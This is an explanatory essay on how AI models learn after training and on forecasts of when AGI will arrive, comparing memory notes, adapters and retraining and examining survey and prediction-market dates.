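| Adapters | A small set of added weights | Works for small changes, less well for large new skills |
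| Periodic retraining | The model's main weights | Slow, and the new version needs new tests |

Anthropic's Claude can seem to remember a user because a program saves information from earlier chats in a separate database. Transformer compares this to the way the man in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories, tattoos clues on his body.

An adapter, also called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), does change how the model itself responds. If W is a table of weights in the original model, the developer leaves it alone and adds the product of two much smaller tables, B and A:

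W′ = W + B × A

A table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns holds 100 million weights. If B has 10,000 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 10,000 columns, together they hold 320,000 weights, about 0.3% as many. Google's Vertex AI service lets companies adapt its Gemini models this way.

As of 2026, some firms sell services that update a model's weights based on everyday use. Trajectory, a startup with 18 employees, lets a customer connect an open model to its work software, collects feedback on the model's performance, and automatically retrains it, according to Inc. Russia. Its customers include Harvey, which uses it to train models in the finer points of contract analysis, and Rogo, which uses it to train them in business valuation. Thinking Machines Lab, Prime Intellect and Applied Compute offer competing services. The existence of these services doesn't show how many corrections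 a model needs before it improves. Also, Harvey's training on contracts doesn't improve Rogo's finance model unless someone merges the two models.

Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, treats that merging as a separate problem from updating one customer's weights, and probably a harder one, though he expects researchers to solve it eventually. He also explains why personal weights would be expensive. A chip has to read a model's weights from memory to produce each new piece of text, and one reading can serve many conversations at once. For DeepSeek V3, a large open model, he estimates that efficient use takes more than 2,400 simultaneous streams of text. A big company could supply that many for its own version, but a single user with a private set of weights might use computing a hundred times less efficiently.

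Developers have a reason to pool what copies of a model learn, because one merged model can serve all customers in large batches. The reason would be weaker if each customer's training were stored in a small adapter, since customers with different adapters can still share the main weights. Customers also have to agree to pooling. Patel expects developers to offer discounts to businesses that allow training on their sessions, and perhaps to withhold their best models from those that refuse.

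Researchers are also looking for designs that learn without such workarounds. In Google's Nested Learning, some layers change quickly in response to new information and others change slowly to protect older skills. HOPE, a model built on this idea, did better than standard models on several tests, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the tests didn't include learning new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". Its lead author, Ali Behrouz, also doubted that it would be enough. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning during 2026, but that August Patel was still writing about it as something yet to arrive.

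### How far written memory can go

Patel's saxophone example, which is meant to show that notes will never be enough, involves students who have never played before. A language model that starts a new session still has everything it learned in training, so it is more like an accomplished saxophonist who forgets each rehearsal. Notes wouldn't teach a beginner to play, but this player could learn from them which key the band uses and where the singer likes to slow down.

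Much of what a new employee learns is facts about the firm, such as who approves a payment or why it stopped using a supplier. Written memory suits such facts well. Waymo's maps similarly store details of each street, so the car's computer can focus on what has changed, and Waymo can record a new stop sign without retraining its cars on what stop signs mean. To teach the cars a skill, such as reacting to a driver who cuts across three lanes, Waymo changes the model's weights.

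GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also count against the saxophone example. With the same weights, the model did far better when it kept its reasoning than when it kept only its own notes. The notes had therefore failed mainly because they left out useful information, and a fuller written record fixed most of the problem. However, this evidence comes from games that last minutes rather than jobs that last years.

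The example is much stronger for abilities that a model lacks to begin with. No notes have yet enabled robots to do complex, open-ended work, even though people can describe such work easily. Some office skills may be similar, such as sensing when a client is about to walk away. An employer could look for these skills by repeatedly improving a model's notes and seeing where its work stops getting better while a new employee's work still does. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks that larger systems with workarounds such as notes will become indistinguishable from human learners. Patel thinks they can't do whole jobs as well as people. They disagree about how much of a typical job depends on skills that better notes can't give a model, and nobody has measured this across many occupations.

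### Slow learners doing the research

A slow learner could also become a fast one indirectly, by helping to invent a better way of learning. Patel says this is the AI laboratories' plan for jobs that present unfamiliar problems every day. They intend to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve data efficiency. He asks whether systems that lack human data efficiency can do the research needed to achieve it, and criticises both people who dismiss the idea and people who assume it would lead straight to a godlike machine.

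The plan is consistent because a discovery has to happen only once and every later model can use it, so researchers can tolerate many failed attempts. If one experiment in 100,000 finds an important improvement and each costs $100, finding it costs about $10 million, which a large laboratory can afford. If each experiment costs $1 million, the total rises to $100 billion. The plan therefore depends heavily on whether cheap experiments give reliable results.

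Automated researchers might be able to solve some parts of the problem. A program can train a small model on a fixed amount of text and measure its loss on unseen text, which gives the kind of automatic score reinforcement learning needs. Kim and colleagues and Mandal and colleagues found their savings in experiments like this. But a method that works on 100 million tokens may not work on 10 trillion, and a lower loss doesn't prove that a model will learn a job from its mistakes. Testing that directly could take months of work in a real job for each method, and automated researchers would have to wait for the results as people do.

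The kind of discovery that is missing also matters. According to the reply to Byrnes, the main pieces are already known, including internal models of the world, replay of past experience and synthetic data, and researchers mostly have to combine them and make them work on a large scale. Present systems could plausibly try thousands of combinations. Byrnes thinks the brain uses a method nobody has found yet. If he is right, the research would be unlike most of what the models trained on, and slow learners are weakest at unfamiliar work.

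A commenter on the same essay expects ordinary scaling to produce a "hobbled" AGI, one that learns deep skills slowly and so doesn't lead quickly to superintelligence. He adds that someone could invent a method for learning such skills quickly at any time, and that laboratories could then build it into their largest models within about a year. He cites as a precedent reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, which became a central part of training for every leading model during 2025. That method fit easily into laboratories' existing training. A method that changed a model's weights during use would need new safety tests and new arrangements with customers, so it might take longer to reach products.

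## What forecasters expect and which AGI they mean

Published forecasts give AGI an even chance of arriving by dates ranging from 2027 to 2098. Forecasters answered questions that defined AGI differently, which explains part of this spread. Very few of the questions concern how fast the system learns.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast public events, has one question about the first "weakly general AI" and another about the first "general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with very good forecasting records. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. It collected its newest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak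 a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Forecast | What would count | Median date | Limit on how much the system may practise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes four tests that a typical graduate could easily pass | September 2027 | 100 hours for one game, and fewer than ten past papers for one exam |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | One system passes a harder conversation test, assembles a model car and does very well on two benchmarks | November 2030 | None |
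| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 | None |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | None |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 | None |

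### Criteria that involve learning

Only the easier Metaculus question explicitly tests learning speed. An earlier version of it, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, requires the system to learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play. This limit is generous, at about fifty times as long as people practiced to set the human reference scores for Atari games. It also doesn't count whatever the system learned before it started to play.

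Another criterion requires the system to score well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams. It may train on any number of other mathematics problems, so the criterion prevents it from rehearsing for this one exam but doesn't require it to learn fast in general. The two remaining tests cover conversation and common-sense reading.

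The harder question drops these limits. Its criteria, listed in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, include a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose the machine and the assembly of a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions. The system needs to succeed only once at each, and a developer could train a robot on a million assemblies beforehand. A system with fixed skills could therefore meet the harder question's criteria but not the easier one's. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a small play-money betting market, raises the same worry about a "rigid model" that can't create new abilities for itself.

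The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a system to do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at a running cost of no more than five times that of human labour. It compares the system with professionals as they performed in 2025. A system could therefore meet the definition in 2040 without being able to keep up with changes in those jobs since 2025, an ability that is essential according to the argument from a changing world.

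AI Impacts' definition for tasks might require superhuman learning, depending on what people count as a task. If "learn how a new employer does things" counts, machines would have to do it better than any person. The definition for occupations requires less, because engineers could build a separate machine for each occupation and train it for as long as necessary.

### How much the wording changes the date

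The AI Impacts median for occupations is 56 years later than the median for tasks, when it should be no later. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. A stricter requirement for learning can't explain the later date, since the occupation definition is the looser one. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Respondents may think of harder cases when a question mentions whole jobs.

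The gap was even larger in the 2023 round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, so quoting only the date for tasks leaves out a much later forecast. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalysed those answers, combining both wordings and changing the statistical method, and got a median of 2073.

In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that science would continue undisrupted, and its *FAQ* describes the other rounds as very similar. The medians therefore don't account for the possibility that a war or a long government ban stops the research.

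The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance by 2050. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so the overall chance would pass 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because medians of different answers don't combine exactly.)

AGI also counts as existing for this forecast only when more than half the panel agrees that it does, so a panelist who expects colleagues to be slow to agree should give a later date than the one they expect for the technology itself. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe an earlier dispute over a question of this type, after which the institute revised its report.

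Forecasts on Metaculus can move a long way even when the question stays the same. In February 2026, the median date for the first general AI system was April 2033. It was February 2033 in June and November 2030 by late October. Between June and October, the median for weakly general AI moved from June 2028 to September 2027.

In October, the middle half of the forecast for weakly general AI ran from 23 September 2026 to November 2029. The range could start in the past because the question resolves to the day when someone first publicly described a qualifying system, even if the judges decide later. Some forecasters may think such a system already exists.

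Metaculus also has a question about how long superintelligence will take to follow weak AGI, which is closer to the argument from copies. The median is 28 months, with a middle range from about eight months to almost ten years. Counting 28 months from September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI system, though few people would expect superintelligence to arrive before general AI. Only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,900 for general AI, and some of their answers may be old, so the 28 months is a weak guide to how quickly superintelligence would follow AGI.

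Huang used a loose definition of AGI when he said, in an interview reported by R&D World, that it had already been achieved. He meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

### Forecasts that depend on learning speed

Some individual forecasters give learning speed as the main reason for their forecasts. The most confident of them, a sceptic writing in late 2025, gave AGI less than a 0.1% chance of arriving by the end of 2032. The sceptic argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data, that AI learns thousands of times too slowly, and that more data and computing can't make up the difference. The reply to Byrnes cites this forecast as an example of concluding from the data-efficiency gap that AGI is far off.

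The sceptic estimated that AlphaStar played at least 2,500 times as much as a professional, which is within the range of 350 to 6,000 times estimated from DeepMind's technical details. The sceptic divided a doubtful 60,000 years of machine play by a deliberately exaggerated 23 years of human play, so the two errors partly cancel.

The sceptic also argued that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any scientific or academic field, despite reading most of what people have written. That claim has held up less well. It may have been true in 2025, but the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that people now use AI to answer mathematical problems that had been open for decades. One confirmed solution is enough to refute the claim. Astra's FrontierMath score doesn't count, because the people who set those problems already had the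 answers. OpenAI's proposed solution to the fluid-flow problem would count if mathematicians accept it.

These results weaken the claim that slow learners can't produce anything new, but they don't show that the models learn quickly. Computers can check many proofs, so developers can give a model almost unlimited practice in mathematics. Psychotherapy and private negotiations are better examples for the sceptic, because there are few records to learn from and no automatic way to check the result.

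The sceptic also relied on the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already had would take five times the world's annual electricity generation. If he is right, nobody has done it, so something else must have raised the best score on ARC-AGI-3 under the Standard harness from 0.50% to 62.7% between March and September 2026. Progress can therefore continue even if one kind of scaling reaches a limit. Astra's results on the same games are also a counterexample, at least for short tasks, to the claim that AI always needs far more experience than people.

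Even if all the sceptic's arguments were right, a 0.1% chance of AGI within seven years would be hard to justify. Suppose AGI needs a learning method that nobody has found, and would follow quickly once someone found that method. That 0.1% then means about a 1 in 7,000 chance of finding the method in any given year. But the sceptic also says that nobody knows how long the discovery will take, and therefore can't be that sure it won't come in the next few years.

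The sceptic defends the forecast by noting that the medians of experts and superforecasters are later than 2045. But a late median is compatible with a sizeable chance of an early date. Researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, a hundred times the sceptic's probability for a date five years earlier.

Patel agrees that current models learn badly on the job, but in December 2025 he expected AGI within a decade or two. He defined it as AI that could completely automate something like 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He expected it to take that long because jobs are full of small skills nobody can train for in advance. He gives the example of a biologist who had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel replies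 that each laboratory prepares its slides differently. A human assistant just learns the task, he says, but building a separate training programme for every such task would not be worthwhile.

He expects human-level continual learning to arrive in stages, taking five to ten years from 2025. Rivals would copy each advance, so he does not expect the first company with a partial solution to pull far ahead. The explosive gains would come after AGI, when billions of AI copies could merge what they learned. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, uses a similar definition of AGI (90% of knowledge-work jobs) and gives an even chance of reaching it by 2034. He mentions continual learning as one thing that could delay AGI, if notes turn out to be a poor substitute for it.

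Patel also thought that in 2026 AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning. The retraining services some startups sell are a partial example.

His doubts about automated research are harder to assess. He found it "super implausible" that AIs doing research without a child's ability to learn would discover the method that human researchers had failed to find. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. These are the companies' own figures, and a day of agent effort may achieve much less than a day of human work. They show that slow learners can do a lot of research work, but it is still unknown whether they can come up with a better way of learning.

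Patel's forecast is hard to test because he expects his own standard to change. He says that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. He expects that in 2030, after much more progress, he will again find that something is missing. This is a fair account of how people learn what jobs involve, but it means that people could later disagree about whether he was right because they define AGI differently.

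Byrnes also thinks existing methods lack something fundamental. In expecting the missing method to need very little computing, he relies more on estimates of how much computing the brain does than on data efficiency. He also points to features of the brain that language models don't have, such as continual learning. Better data efficiency in ordinary models would therefore not refute him directly. The discussion with his critics gives no date for the discovery. One critic objects that even if an AGI could fit on a gaming graphics card, training it to adulthood on that card might take years or decades.

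That commenter expects scaling alone to produce a "hobbled" AGI. He thinks it will probably appear as models grow from ten trillion weights to a quadrillion, and that hardware for models of that size will be widely available in three to five years. He expects reinforcement learning to give them useful skills despite their poor data efficiency. The refitted Chinchilla law and Astra's lack of lasting learning are consistent with the "hobbled" part, but the forecast's main claim is about models that don't exist yet.

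If a system could do most office work in the 2030s, the commenter and Patel could still disagree about what happens next. Patel's AGI would already learn on the job, so merging its copies would speed it up enormously. The commenter's AGI would need another breakthrough before that could happen.

### What these forecasts are evidence of

Surveys are good evidence of what researchers believe and how their beliefs change, but weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive, and weaker still of how fast it will learn. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says expert surveys capture direct knowledge of the field, but warns of biases and that the wording of questions can greatly affect the answers.

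The results also depend on who responded. AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the places AI Impacts drew its list from. These researchers may know more about unreleased systems, but they also have a financial interest in optimism.

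Experts' forecasts can also vary widely around the median. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60% chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

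Researchers have recently tended to predict progress in checkable skills later than it came. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, respondents in 2023 thought AI would need 27 years to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. The fluid-flow problem is one of these, so if OpenAI's solution holds, their estimate was more than two decades too long. In spring 2026, the median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR added a model to its results that reached 3.1 hours on the same measure.

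This record doesn't justify moving every AGI date forward. Models can practise most in mathematics and software, so results there are weak evidence of how they would do at work that gives them few examples and slow feedback.

In a small October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 52.4% said AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, but 66% said AGI already exists or will within five years (Playtech, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 2026). At least 18% must have given both answers, so a fair number seem to expect the breakthrough soon. The published results don't show whether respondents had learning speed in mind.

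Researchers could ask forecasters about learning directly. To get a date for human-level learning on the job, they could ask when an AI system will do as well as a typical new employee after six weeks in an office job, given the same instructions and corrections and no earlier training for that employer. They could then ask how much less time the system would need if a thousand copies had already worked for other employers, which would show how much forecasters expect from pooling the copies' experience.
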